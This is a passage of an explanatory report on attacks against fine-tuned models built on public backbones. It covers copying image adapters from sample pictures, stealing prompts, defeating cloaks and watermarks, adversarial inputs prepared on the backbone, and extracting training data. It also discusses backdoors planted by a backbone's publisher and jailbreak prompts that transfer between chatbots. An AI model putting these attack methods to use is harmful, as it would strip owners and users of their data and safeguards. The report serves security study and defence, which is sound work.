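Subliminal learning could matter to an owner who tries to prevent copying by having the model refuse questions about its speciality, since its answers on other subjects may still carry traces of the delta. But these experiments transferred simple preferences, and they are far from showing that lists of numbers could teach a model to draft contracts. An attacker who wants that skill will get much more from asking the model for contracts.

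## Can an image generator's style or character adapter be remade from sample pictures?

Sellers of image adapters publish sample pictures because customers want to see a style or character before they pay for it. An attacker can use these pictures to train a new adapter on the same public backbone, whereas to copy a language model, an attacker has to collect its answers.

### How owners train a style or character adapter

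Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses each training picture into a smaller array of numbers, its latent z. The training program mixes z with random noise ε, and the network has to work out the noise from the mixture and the picture's caption c. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, give the mixture at step t as

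z_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where α_t falls from 1 to 0 as the noise takes over. If f is the network, the denoising loss is

‖ε − f(z_t, t, c)‖²

Suppose one number in the latent is 2, the noise is 1, and √α_t is 0.8, so that √(1 − α_t) is 0.6. The network receives 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If it predicts noise of 0.5, this number adds (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 to the loss. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

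Newer backbones such as FLUX.2 use a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts the difference between the latent and the noise. Owners can train a LoRA with either method.

The owner usually puts an invented trigger word in the captions, as in "a painting in sks style". The backbone has learned little about this word, so training can attach the new look to it. *SDXL & SD1 LoRA training*, documentation from the popular adapter-sharing site Civitai, recommends a trigger word for characters and styles. *StyleGuard* (2025) explains that DreamBooth, a widely used way of teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures, also trains on ordinary pictures with captions such as "a painting", so that the model can still generate other kinds of paintings.

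An adapter's owner needs few pictures to train it. fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs* offers 1,503 adapters for one recent generator, some trained on about five pictures and others on about ten. Their author says that earlier models rarely gave results this good, but doesn't claim that so few pictures can produce a flawless adapter. *Suppress Content Shift* (2024) used 30 pictures per adapter, and training usually took less than half an hour.

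### The advertisement as a training set

An attacker copying an image classifier gets only labels from it and has to find or generate the pictures separately. An image generator produces the pictures itself, and pictures are the main data its owner trained on. The attacker still needs captions, but a captioning model can write them.

Advertising for an adapter can supply enough pictures to remake it. Runware's *Train a LoRA, then generate with it on the same API* gives ten images as the minimum for training a style adapter. To demonstrate the results, the page displays ten pictures in the same style, six from the training set and four generated.

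Generated pictures are already common as training data. The fal author's sets include favourites from earlier generated images. Song, Liu and Shou (2025), in *OmniConsistency*, had GPT-4o redraw pictures from the internet in 22 styles, such as watercolour and pixel art. Annotators removed results with wrong poses, distorted details or inconsistent styles, which left 80 to 150 pairs per style. Song and colleagues then trained a separate adapter on each set, using the public model FLUX.1 dev and a single GPU. This training transferred styles from a closed model to a public one, but they did not measure how closely the 22 adapters matched GPT-4o. Their comparison with GPT-4o used five other adapters from a sharing site.

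### A test with 28 painters

Direct tests of remade adapters are rare. The closest is by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*. For each of 28 artists, they used DreamBooth to fine-tune a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four to six of the artist's works. They then used this teacher model to generate new pictures in the artist's style, and trained a student model on those pictures alone.

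The researchers compared the students' pictures with the teachers' using CSD, a measure of style similarity on which identical styles score 1. Students trained with DreamBooth scored 0.830, and a later run with ten pictures per artist scored 0.844. Students scored 0.460 when the researchers spoiled the training pictures with the strongest defence they tried.

A student built on Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.845, so the attacker apparently didn't need the teacher's exact backbone. This student did slightly worse than the one on the original backbone on ArtFID, a second measure where lower is better (20.3 against 17.8). On either measure, changing the backbone hurt performance much less than it did for StolenLoRA's copies of classifiers, although the two backbones here are closely related.

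The experiment doesn't use LoRA. Gao and colleagues tried DreamBooth, which here adjusts the generator's own weights, and textual inversion, which leaves them unchanged and learns only the numbers that represent one new word. Even the textual inversion student scored 0.792. A LoRA can change far more than textual inversion can, though less than full fine-tuning, so a LoRA student would probably do about as well.

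The high score for textual inversion also suggests that the backbone could already produce most of these styles. The artists include Monet, Klimt, Munch and Picasso, whose paintings are all over the internet. An unknown illustrator's style may be harder to copy. Scoring two batches of pictures from the same teacher against each other would help show whether 0.83 is already close to the practical maximum.

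Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, did use LoRA, but to imitate general image services rather than adapters. They trained a public model on 500 pictures from each service. A careless attacker can evidently damage a good public model this way. Its score on an automatic quality measure with a maximum of 5 fell in 15 of 16 cases, even though nobody had tampered with the pictures. With animal pictures from the generator PixArt, for example, the score fell from 4.63 to 3.10. The researchers didn't measure whether the copy had become more like the service.

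### From pictures to weights in one step

An attacker may not have to train anything. In *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward*, Duan and Chen (2026) built i2L, a network that takes one or more pictures and outputs the weights of a style LoRA. It predicts each row of the LoRA's A matrices and each column of its B matrices separately. An adapter of rank k on L weight matrices has 2kL of these rows and columns, or 2,048 for rank 16 on 64 matrices.

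During training, i2L takes some pictures in one style and produces an adapter, which is attached to a frozen image generator. The generator must then reproduce another picture in the same style but with different content, and the error is backpropagated through the adapter to update i2L. Training took about seven days on eight A100 GPUs for each of three backbones, but Duan and Chen have published the trained networks, so an attacker doesn't need to repeat it.

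Tests of i2L used four reference pictures per style and measured how well the results fitted a written description of the style. i2L scored about 25.5 on Z-Image and FLUX.2, compared with 23.8 for the best of eight other methods, but only 21.1 on the third backbone, HiDream-O1. None of the eight methods trained a LoRA in the usual way on the same pictures, so it's unclear how much quality an attacker gives up by using i2L, which is faster.

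### What the samples leave out

A style adapter, unlike a character adapter, should change how any subject looks. If all the samples are portraits, the copy may learn faces along with brushwork and put them into landscapes. Duan and Chen describe this kind of leakage, in which a picture of a cat makes generated dogs look like cats. Varied samples reduce the risk, and a seller who wants to show off a style's range will tend to provide them.

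A character has to be recognisable from picture to picture. If the samples show her only from the front, the copy may get the back of her coat wrong, while the original adapter may have learned it from the owner's drawings. A style measure such as CSD wouldn't detect this mistake. *ConsiStyle* (2025) trained DreamBooth LoRAs for particular subjects on generated pictures in 250 steps, which shows that the training is easy. But it used these adapters as a baseline for another method and had no original adapter to match. None of the experiments in this section measures how well a remade character adapter preserves the character's identity.

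An adapter remade from samples is also weak on unusual prompts, because the samples only show what the original does with prompts its seller chose, usually ones that make it look good. An attacker who can also buy pictures can order the missing ones, such as a side view, an angry expression or the character under water.

The copy may also behave differently from the original when customers combine it with other adapters. Such combinations are common. *ZipLoRA* (2023) merges a subject adapter with a style adapter, and *Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs* (2026) does so with adapters that hobbyists have shared. The earlier two-layer network shows how two adapters can give the same output alone but different outputs when combined with a third. The secret changes could be 1 and 2 or 2 and 1, and both pairs turn an input of 1 into 6. If a customer adds another adapter that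 raises the first layer's weight by 1, the first pair gives 3 × 3 = 9 and the second gives 4 × 2 = 8.

The copy can still be useful. Duan and Chen combined their predicted adapters with modules that control depth, brightness and the editing of selected areas, and the images in their examples kept the style. A buyer who wants the style in new scenes may be satisfied, but one whose workflow is tuned to the original adapter could notice the difference.

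### Copying the prompt instead

Some styles don't need an adapter because the right prompt can produce them, and people sell such prompts. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, estimated that the top 50 sellers on the marketplace PromptBase sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months, for roughly $4 each. The buyer gets a template and changes the subject, for example from a fox to a lighthouse.

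The sample pictures can give these templates away too. EvoStealer, by Wu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Text-to-Image Models to Prompt Template Stealing*, works without training:

1. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures, separates each sample's subject from its style.
2. The model compares several descriptions, keeps what they have in common and mixes the rest into new candidate templates.
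3. The program scores each candidate by how well its text fits the samples and how closely a picture made from it resembles one of them.
4. The best candidates go into the next round.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 50 templates for DALL·E 3, with five samples each. The table gives the average of five similarity scores, out of 100, when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. CLIP Interrogator is an older tool that matches pictures with stock phrases.

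| Templates | Subjects | CLIP Interrogator | EvoStealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | In the samples | 70.9 | 79.5 |
| Easy | New | 68.7 | 79.1 |
| Hard | In the samples | 68.5 | 75.2 |
| Hard | New | 63.5 | 74.2 |

EvoStealer's templates worked almost as well on new subjects as on the ones in the samples. DALL·E 3 had made those samples from text alone, which helped the attacker because a prompt that reproduces the style was certain to exist. But an adapter's owner may have trained it because no prompt gave the right result.

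Attackers can also do most of this work on their own computers. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Prometheus, a method that adds descriptive phrases to a prompt one at a time and keeps those that bring a local model's picture closer to the sample. It recovered prompts written for Midjourney and DALL·E without paid queries to either.

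A stolen prompt contains no weights, so using it on the backbone without the adapter can only draw on what the backbone learned in training. Trying one is still a sensible first step for an attacker, because if it reproduces the style, the adapter was adding little and doesn't need to be remade.

### Cloaking the samples

An owner can try to make the samples useless for training. Cloaking changes a picture's pixels slightly, so that people see almost no difference but the encoder produces a misleading latent. Gao and colleagues' system, WaveGuard, pushes each picture's latent towards that of an unrelated black-and-white image. It may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They compared it with three other cloaks under the same limit:

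| Cloak | Seconds per picture | Style similarity of the DreamBooth student |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.830 |
| Mist | 20.4 | 0.460 |
| CosAttack | 17.7 | 0.539 |
| AdvWM | 0.03 | 0.628 |
| WaveGuard | 0.025 | 0.640 |

Twenty seconds is acceptable for an owner who wants to cloak ten advertisements but too slow for a service that sells thousands of pictures an hour. WaveGuard is much faster and alters the pictures least, but its protection is weaker.

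Attackers can remove much of this protection. In a separate set of runs, students scored 0.859 on clean pictures and 0.613 on cloaked ones. Compressing the cloaked pictures as JPEGs raised the score to 0.760. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to clean it up, raised it to 0.825, undoing 86% of the cloak's effect.

Samples the owner published before cloaking them are another weakness. With eight clean pictures and two cloaked ones, the student scored 0.816, close to the 0.844 for ten clean ones. With five of each, it did no better than with ten cloaked pictures. An attacker who knew which five were clean could leave out the cloaked ones, but telling them apart may be difficult. In a test of RAPID's cloak, a standard method for detecting outliers did no better than chance.

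RAPID builds the cloak into the service's decoder, so protection adds no time per picture. For the copy of PixArt's animals, it cut the quality score from 3.10 to 1.59. Wang and colleagues then tested attackers who tried to overcome the cloak. Passing the pictures through another model's encoder and decoder raised the score to 2.39, and a more robust training method raised it to 2.31. Both scores are still well below 3.10, but these attackers chose from a short list of known remedies, and the owner can't update the cloak on pictures already downloaded.

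These cloaks also depend on the attacker's model having an encoder. HiDream-O1, one of the backbones i2L supports, works directly on pixels, so cloaks aimed at encoders may affect it less.

### Watermarks that survive retraining

Watermarking an adapter's sample pictures may help its owner prove that someone trained a copy on them, though it can't prevent the training. The watermark has to carry over into the pictures the copy makes, a property researchers call radioactivity.

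In 2025, Meintz and colleagues found that existing watermarks for diffusion models failed this test. Either the encoder discarded the mark when it compressed the picture, or the mark disappeared in the added noise. *HMARK* (2025) argues that a mark survives better if it changes the picture's content, because the next model learns that content.

Newer watermarks do survive when a model is trained on marked pictures. *SERUM* (2026) marked the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained version 1.4 on it. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures found the mark in 77% of the copy's pictures after full fine-tuning and in 52% after LoRA training. An owner who checks 20 pictures from such a LoRA can therefore expect about ten detections, compared with 0.2 from an innocent model. *BitMark* (2025) reports 97% detection when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on marked pictures from a different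 kind of generator. A copy trained on ten advertisements might pick up a weaker mark than one trained on a large collection.

Watermarks built into an adapter mostly protect against theft of the adapter file. *LoRA-Key* (2026) assumes that the attacker has this file and tries to erase its watermark by pruning the weights, training them further or merging them with other adapters. An attacker who trains a new adapter from sample pictures never uses the watermarked weights. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) is more relevant to this attack because its adapter puts a watermark into every picture it helps to make, though the watermark is more visible than one added afterwards and the adapter file is larger than usual. The watermark would expose a remade adapter only if it carried over from the samples into the new adapter's pictures.

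### Selling pictures without the file

Many creators don't hide their adapters. The fal collection, for example, offers the weights of every adapter for download, with instructions. Runware stores a trained adapter in the owner's account and generates pictures through an API that other programs can call. The owner can download the weights, but can also keep them private and build an app that sells only the pictures.

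If an adapter's owner keeps the file and generates pictures on request, customers can't resell the file, merge it with other adapters or search it for traces of the training pictures. But they can order better pictures for training a copy than any advertisement provides, such as a character on a plain background from eight angles.

The large providers rely partly on contracts. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI all forbid customers from training competing models on their output. These terms give a provider grounds to close an account or sue, but the provider first has to notice the copying. Someone who only saves public samples may also never have accepted the terms.

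Prompt sellers face the same problem. After Shen and colleagues reported their attack, PromptBase gave sellers a tool for putting visible watermarks on their samples, but Zhao and colleagues found that Prometheus still worked on pictures with text watermarks. An adapter's seller could show fewer and smaller samples, but might lose buyers. A customer who has bought 30 pictures would still have as many as *Suppress Content Shift* used to train an adapter.

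## What other attacks does a known backbone make possible?

Attackers may also want to make the customized model misread a particular input, such as a banned picture, or reveal the private examples it was trained on, even if they have no use for a copy of the model. A public backbone helps with both attacks because a model fine-tuned from it (its derivative) still processes inputs in much the same way.

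### Why tricks carry over from the backbone

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model answer wrongly. In a picture, the change may shift each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. To find such a change efficiently, an attacker needs the model's weights to calculate how each pixel affects the output. If the weights are secret, the attacker can prepare the change on a surrogate model that they can inspect fully, such as the public backbone, and hope that it also fools the hidden model.

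The backbone has no head for the owner's task, so the attacker tries to disturb its features instead. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, use a simple objective. If f(x) is the list of features for a picture x, the attacker looks for the change e that solves

max over e of 1 − cos(f(x), f(x + e)), with no entry of e larger than ε

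The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see.

For a small e, the backbone's features move by about Je, where J is a matrix that describes how strongly each pixel affects each feature. Fine-tuning turns J into J + E, so the derivative's features move by about

(J + E)e = Je + Ee

If fine-tuning has hardly changed how the network responds to e, then Ee is small compared with Je, and the hidden features move almost as far and in almost the same direction as in the public backbone. If the owner froze the backbone and trained only a head, E is zero.

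The answer changes only if the features move in a direction that matters to the head. The two-feature review classifier from the earlier example had log-odds of 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 for "positive", so an input with features (1, 0) has log-odds of 2.5. Three shifts in its features have different effects:

| Shift in the features | Change in log-odds | New log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0.5), backbone frozen | −4.5 | −2.0 | Negative |
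| (−0.8, 0.5), shift weakened by fine-tuning | −2.1 | 0.4 | Positive |
| (1, 2), backbone frozen | 0 | 2.5 | Positive |

The last shift is the longest, but it doesn't affect the head's output. Transfer is therefore weaker when fine-tuning has changed how the network responds to e, when the head is insensitive to the direction of the shift, or when the model gave its original answer a very high probability. The calculation also becomes unreliable for large changes, because J varies from one input to another.

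### Adversarial pictures

Ban and Dong started this line of work with *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (NeurIPS 2022). They compared backbones with their fine-tuned versions and found that the early layers, which detect edges and textures, had changed least. In their attack, L4A, the attacker searches for one pattern that strongly activates these layers when added to any picture, and can do this before the owner starts fine-tuning.

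Ban and Dong tested the pattern on classifiers fine-tuned for ten tasks. The average error rate was 72% to 78% for two convolutional backbones and 95% for a vision transformer. The rate varied widely between tasks. With one of the convolutional backbones, it was 94% on car models but only 11% on house numbers.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, tailored the change to each picture and chose which layers to disturb according to how far their features moved. They also tested LoRA adapters. The table shows average error rates over ten tasks for vision transformers that had learned from ImageNet by three different methods:

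| Pretraining method | One pattern, full fine-tuning | One pattern, LoRA | Tailored, full fine-tuning | Tailored, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg (with labels) | 34.4% | 45.6% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DINO (without labels) | 23.0% | 48.7% | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| MAE (without labels) | 94.7% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |

A single pattern worked reliably only on the MAE backbone, the type of transformer that Ban and Dong had tested, while tailored changes worked on all three backbones. LoRA gave no protection and was often slightly easier to attack than full fine-tuning, probably because it leaves the backbone's weights unchanged.

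These error rates include mistakes the classifiers would have made anyway, and random guessing on a ten-class task is wrong 90% of the time. Both teams also reported the best result from several settings, but an attacker who can't query the hidden model can't know which setting works best on it. Even so, the results are too strong for these choices to fully explain them.

Arakelyan and colleagues examined which facts about the hidden model help an attacker. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between pairs that shared a backbone. Attacks prepared on the backbone alone worked nearly as well as attacks with full access to the hidden model. They also beat a method that queries the hidden model, but that method was allowed only 10 queries per image, and such methods usually need at least 1,000.

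In another test, the attacker fine-tuned surrogate models from the same backbone, using the same data and settings as the hidden models except for the batch size. On average, adversarial images made with these surrogates worked no better than images made with the backbone alone. An attacker who only wants to fool the model may therefore gain little from imitating the owner's fine-tuning.

### Choosing the wrong answer

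An attacker may want one particular mistake, for example to have a banned picture accepted as a harmless one. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, replaced the objective of moving features away from the original with one that moves them towards a chosen picture x_t:

min over e of ‖f(x + e) − f(x_t)‖

If an altered picture's features match a chosen picture's closely enough, the hidden head gives both the same label, whatever its classes are. After the researchers fine-tuned six encoders on a new dataset, between 84% and 100% of altered pictures received the chosen picture's label, and the average was above 99% for five of the six encoders.

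Most of these encoders were small networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, and Lei and colleagues believe that fine-tuning barely changed their weights. CLIP, a larger public model, was also easy to steer, with average success rates of 89% to nearly 100%, but the main CLIP experiment did not include fine-tuning the encoder.

Using the wrong encoder made the attack less predictable. Across pairs of small encoders with the same architecture but different pretraining methods, its success rate ranged from 4% to almost 100%. Hiding the backbone's identity could therefore stop some attacks of this kind, but an owner couldn't rely on it.

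### When the attacker knows the task

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) attacked classifiers of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. The attacker had a public EEG encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class, but could not query the hidden classifier or see its answers. The attacker used the labelled recordings to calculate the average features of each class, then altered new recordings so that their features moved away from the correct class and towards the others.

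The results fit the first-order argument. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, fell by 31.8 percentage points when the owner had trained only a head and by 14.0 when the owner had fine-tuned the whole encoder. An attack that disturbed the features without regard to the task lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average, while the version that used the labels lowered it by 22.9. The labels evidently help the attacker avoid shifts that have little effect on the head's output.

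The labelled recordings didn't have to closely resemble the owner's. Accuracy still fell by an average of 16.7 points in a test with recordings of one person from another dataset, made with different equipment. However, many of the classifiers were weak even before the attack. Those tested on new people were right only 41% to 58% of the time on a four-way task of recognising imagined movements. The attacker must also be able to alter a recording before it reaches the classifier, which is harder than uploading a picture to a website.

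### Text classifiers and chatbots

Words can't change by a tiny amount the way pixels can, so attacks on text replace words, alter spellings or rephrase sentences. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) described such attacks on hidden classifiers built on public language models, including BERT.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, studied ten pairs of models from the sharing site Hugging Face, each made up of an original and a fine-tuned version. In the main results, 78.6% of the adversarial examples that worked against the original also worked against the fine-tuned version (the introduction gives 71.3%).

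This figure overstates what the attacker gains from the original model, because attacks on the derivatives succeeded 58.2% of the time with ordinary examples. The gain is therefore about 20 percentage points. Most of the original models were also finished classifiers, so they had more in common with their derivatives than a general backbone would.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model easier to fool. All eight derivatives with the BERT architecture were more vulnerable than the models they came from, but both derivatives with the ELECTRA architecture were less vulnerable. ELECTRA is pretrained to spot replaced words, which may help it resist attacks that replace words.

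*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts that defeat a chatbot backbone's safety training transfer best to models fine-tuned from that backbone.

### Making the derivative harder to fool

The most direct defence is to train on adversarial examples. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from a backbone already pretrained this way, and error rates under attack fell below 30% with full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. An owner who builds on such a backbone gets much of this protection without repeating the training.

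An owner can also add adversarial examples during fine-tuning, but this often lowers ordinary accuracy. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, cite a method that raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 82.0% to 68.7%. They propose combining two public encoders trained to resist attacks with a third trained only on the owner's normal data, and giving more weight to whichever is more confident. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, their method averaged 93.6% accuracy on normal pictures, compared with 93.3% for the undefended models.

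Keeping the third encoder secret is also more useful than keeping a small delta secret, because the encoder's weights don't come from a public model that the attacker can use to prepare adversarial pictures. But the owner has to run three encoders instead of one, which partly defeats the purpose of building on a shared backbone.

### Using the backbone to find private training data

A fine-tuned language model is more likely to produce text from its fine-tuning data, but it also readily produces common phrases. Comparing its probabilities with the backbone's helps an attacker tell the two apart. Suppose a medical model and its backbone both give "take the tablets with food" a probability of 1 in 100. The attacker then learns nothing about the private data from that phrase. If the medical model gives an unusual dosing instruction a probability of 1 in 200 and the backbone gives it 1 in 2 million,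 fine-tuning has made the instruction 10,000 times more likely. It probably came from the owner's records, or from something very like them.

The attack mentioned earlier from *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* uses this kind of difference to reconstruct training examples, each consisting of an instruction and a response. The attacker needs three things:

- **Answers with scores:** the service must return scores for the tokens it generates. Of 14 providers the researchers checked, all but one already did so or planned to.
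- **Part of the example:** the attacker must know all or some of either the instruction or the response. The experiments with partial knowledge revealed 25%, 50% or 75% of it.
- **A public model for comparison:** preferably the owner's backbone.

The attack reconstructed examples about 10% better on average than prompting the fine-tuned model, and about 6% better than an older extraction method. When the researchers trained new models on the recovered examples, the improvements were about 9% and 12%. These are moderate gains over methods that already recovered some of the data, and they don't mean an attacker can recover the whole training set.

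The researchers studied only full fine-tuning, not adapters. An adapter with less capacity may memorise less, but their results can't show how much less. They also tested a defence that prevented the extraction while changing the model's performance by no more than 3%.

Image generators can leak training pictures in a similar way. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, ICML 2025) compares a personalized checkpoint with the public generator it came from. The attack exaggerates the difference between the two to steer generation towards the private pictures, and it recovered about 20% of those pictures in most cases. It requires the checkpoint itself, not just pictures generated from it. This is a risk for people who share adapters trained on their own face or unpublished drawings, since anyone who downloads the file can make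 the comparison.

### When the backbone's publisher is the attacker

So far we have assumed that the backbone's publisher is honest. A dishonest publisher can train hidden behaviour into the backbone before release and wait for companies to build on it.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, a 2025 paper presented at ICLR 2026, describes an attack in which the publisher of a base model plants a hidden behaviour that makes fine-tuned versions reveal the instructions they were trained on. The publisher needs only ordinary access to the fine-tuned model. In tests on four public language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private instructions word for word under realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% under more favourable ones. The researchers also tried to detect the hidden behaviour, but an improved attack could evade their check.

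An outsider could expect to recover far less from a backbone that had not been tampered with. A competitor can also send the recovered instructions back to the model and train on its answers.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a different attack on image encoders. The publisher plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern appears in a picture. The publisher then conceals the backdoor so that the released encoder appears harmless, but the backdoor activates when the customer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. The researchers tested this with several well-known types of encoder, including CLIP and DINOv2. A customer who tests only the downloaded encoder could therefore miss the backdoor and would need to test the fine-tuned model as well.

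### What a secret delta prevents

Of these attacks, a secret delta clearly prevents only the recovery of pictures from a personalized checkpoint. The rest rely on the public backbone, on the hidden model's answers, or on both:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Does a secret delta prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs prepared on the backbone | The backbone and a way to submit or alter inputs | No |
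| Recovery of training text by comparison | Answers with token scores, part of each example, a public model | No |
| Recovery of training pictures by comparison | The personalized checkpoint and the backbone | Yes, if the checkpoint's internal values are hidden too |
| Retrieval of training data through a planted behaviour | Control of the backbone before release, ordinary answers later | No |
| Planted backdoor | Control of the backbone before release, a way to submit the pattern | No |

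Secrecy still hinders an attacker who prepares adversarial inputs, because they can't calculate exactly how the hidden model will respond to a changed input or test that input on it in private. The effect is largest when the owner has retrained the whole network and smallest when the only secret is a head on a frozen backbone.

An owner can disable the published form of the text-recovery attack by withholding token scores, whether or not the weights are secret. The owner's main protection against a dishonest publisher is the choice of backbone, which they have to make before fine-tuning produces a delta to hide.

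## Can the adapter and the user's inputs both be kept secret?

A hospital may refuse to send patients' records to a company that sells a diagnostic model, and the company may refuse to send the hospital its adapter. But producing a diagnosis requires calculating Wx + Dx at every adapted layer, where x comes from the hospital's records and D = (α/r)BA is the company's secret. Whichever of them runs this calculation on its own computer can read both x and D.

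There are three main ways around this. Both parties can send their secrets to a machine that neither can look into. The hospital can encrypt its numbers in a way that still allows arithmetic. Or both can split their numbers into random-looking shares and calculate on those. All three take extra time or money, so some designers have tried a simpler method, in which the user sends features from inside the model to the server instead of the original text.

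### Sending features instead of text

In split inference, the user's device runs a few of the model's layers and a server runs the rest. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system that does this over the internet. The user's GPU runs the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers, and a cloud server runs the 28 in between. For each token, the device sends about 8 KB of features and receives about the same amount back.

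A round trip took about 80 milliseconds, so the system predicts several tokens ahead and checks them in one trip. This produced an average of 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip. The system generated about nine tokens a second, or about eight with the larger Mistral NeMo 12B, and both speeds are fast enough for a conversation. The larger model needed only 4.9 GB of graphics memory on the user's side.

The privacy was much less impressive, as an attack recovered about 59% of the tokens when the user's device ran two initial layers and about 35% when it ran eight. Cunningham's analysis also assumes that the server doesn't know the weights of the user's layers. With a public backbone, this is true only if someone has changed those layers, for example with a private adapter. This setup could suit a company that runs its own adapter on its own device, but an owner who sells access would have to give that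 part of the adapter to the customer.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested a server that knows all the weights. Their attack, ActInv, works as follows:

1. The server starts with random embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.
2. It runs them through its own copy of the user's layers and compares the result with the features it received.
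3. It adjusts the embeddings to reduce the difference and repeats this 2,000 times.
4. It replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary and reads off the text.

In a small example, the user's layer turns a word's two numbers (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and the server receives (3, 1). The server calculates a = 2 and b = 1 and looks up the word closest to (2, 1). If the user adds noise and sends (3.1, 0.8), the server gets (1.95, 1.15), which is still closest to the same word unless another word lies very near it. Noise has to be large compared with the distances between words to hide anything, and noise that large also makes the model's output worse.

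Fan and Wang tested the attack on ten public models, with the first five layers of each on the user's side. On questions that patients had asked doctors, it recovered 99.5% of the tokens sent to Qwen3 30B and 92.1% of those sent to Falcon3 1B, its lowest result. Recovering a short general question sent to Qwen3 8B took about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Noise had the effect the small example suggests. For Qwen3 0.6B, the attack recovered 98% of medical tokens without noise, 91% with noise of variance 0.1, and 3% with noise of variance 1, but at variance 1 the model's answers were also useless. Running more layers on the device helped somewhat. When the device also set half of the feature values to zero, the attack recovered 99.6% of tokens with two layers on the device and 75.8% with seven.

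Fan and Wang propose a better defence, PriPert, which changes the features in the directions that most disrupt reconstruction while affecting the answer as little as possible. In one example, the model still answered sensibly and the reconstructed question was mostly nonsense, but the reconstruction contained "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast", so the server could still guess the topic.

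The attack in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reconstructs text from the last layer's features, and the one in *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) uses the features at both ends of the server's part of the model to recover the user's question and the model's reply. The second attack fits Cunningham's arrangement, in which the user keeps the final layers so that the server won't see the reply.

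The adapter is also exposed if it modifies the server's layers, because the user sees the features that enter and leave those layers. Split inference on a public backbone can therefore expose both the adapter and the user's inputs.

### One machine that both parties check

The service that Li and colleagues built on Intel TDX puts the public backbone, the adapter, the user's input and the answer into one TEE. The TEE here is a whole virtual machine, called a trust domain.

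The customer and the adapter's owner each go through remote attestation, as described earlier, before sending the machine anything secret:

1. The operator starts the trust domain from a fixed, read-only image.
2. The customer and the owner each request a signed report over their own encrypted connection. It contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of the challenge, the connection's public key, the party's role and the start-up log, among other things.
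3. Besides the usual checks, each party recomputes the hash, using the public key that it sees on its own connection.
4. The owner sends the key to the encrypted adapter. The service decrypts the adapter inside the trust domain and checks that it is the approved one.
5. The customer sends the input and receives the answer over the same connection.

Including the public key in the hash stops an operator from passing on a genuine report while receiving the secrets on a different machine, because that machine's different public key would produce a hash that doesn't match. Either party can refuse on its own. The service also requires each party to prove its role, so a customer can't use the owner's functions, and the owner can supply the adapter's key but can't read inputs or answers.

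Li and colleagues started the service five times on real TDX hardware. The checks accepted three normal starts. They rejected one start in which an altered program still reported the approved program's name, and another with altered start-up settings. In both rejected cases, the adapter's key and the inputs stayed with their owners.

An attacker may also swap the backbone's weights after the check, because some programs verify a file and then open it again to load it. When the researchers made this swap, all 180 outputs changed, but none changed if the program loaded the same bytes it had verified. A read-only image also prevents the swap.

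The adapter in these experiments extracts hotel and restaurant requirements from conversations, using the small public model Qwen3 0.6B. On all 400 test conversations, the service produced exactly the same tokens as the same model running in the trust domain without the service. Both got every requirement right in 60% of conversations. The same adapter scored 62% on an ordinary GPU, a difference that could be due to chance. This adapter would be worth stealing, because the backbone without it scored 14% with three worked examples in its prompt.

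The service took 0.94% longer than the model alone. But both ran inside TDX, so this figure covers only the time spent on connections, message handling and scheduling. It leaves out the slowdown from TDX itself and the larger slowdown from using a CPU instead of a GPU. A typical request took about 1.4 seconds to generate at most 64 tokens, using a model less than a tenth the size of Mistral 7B.

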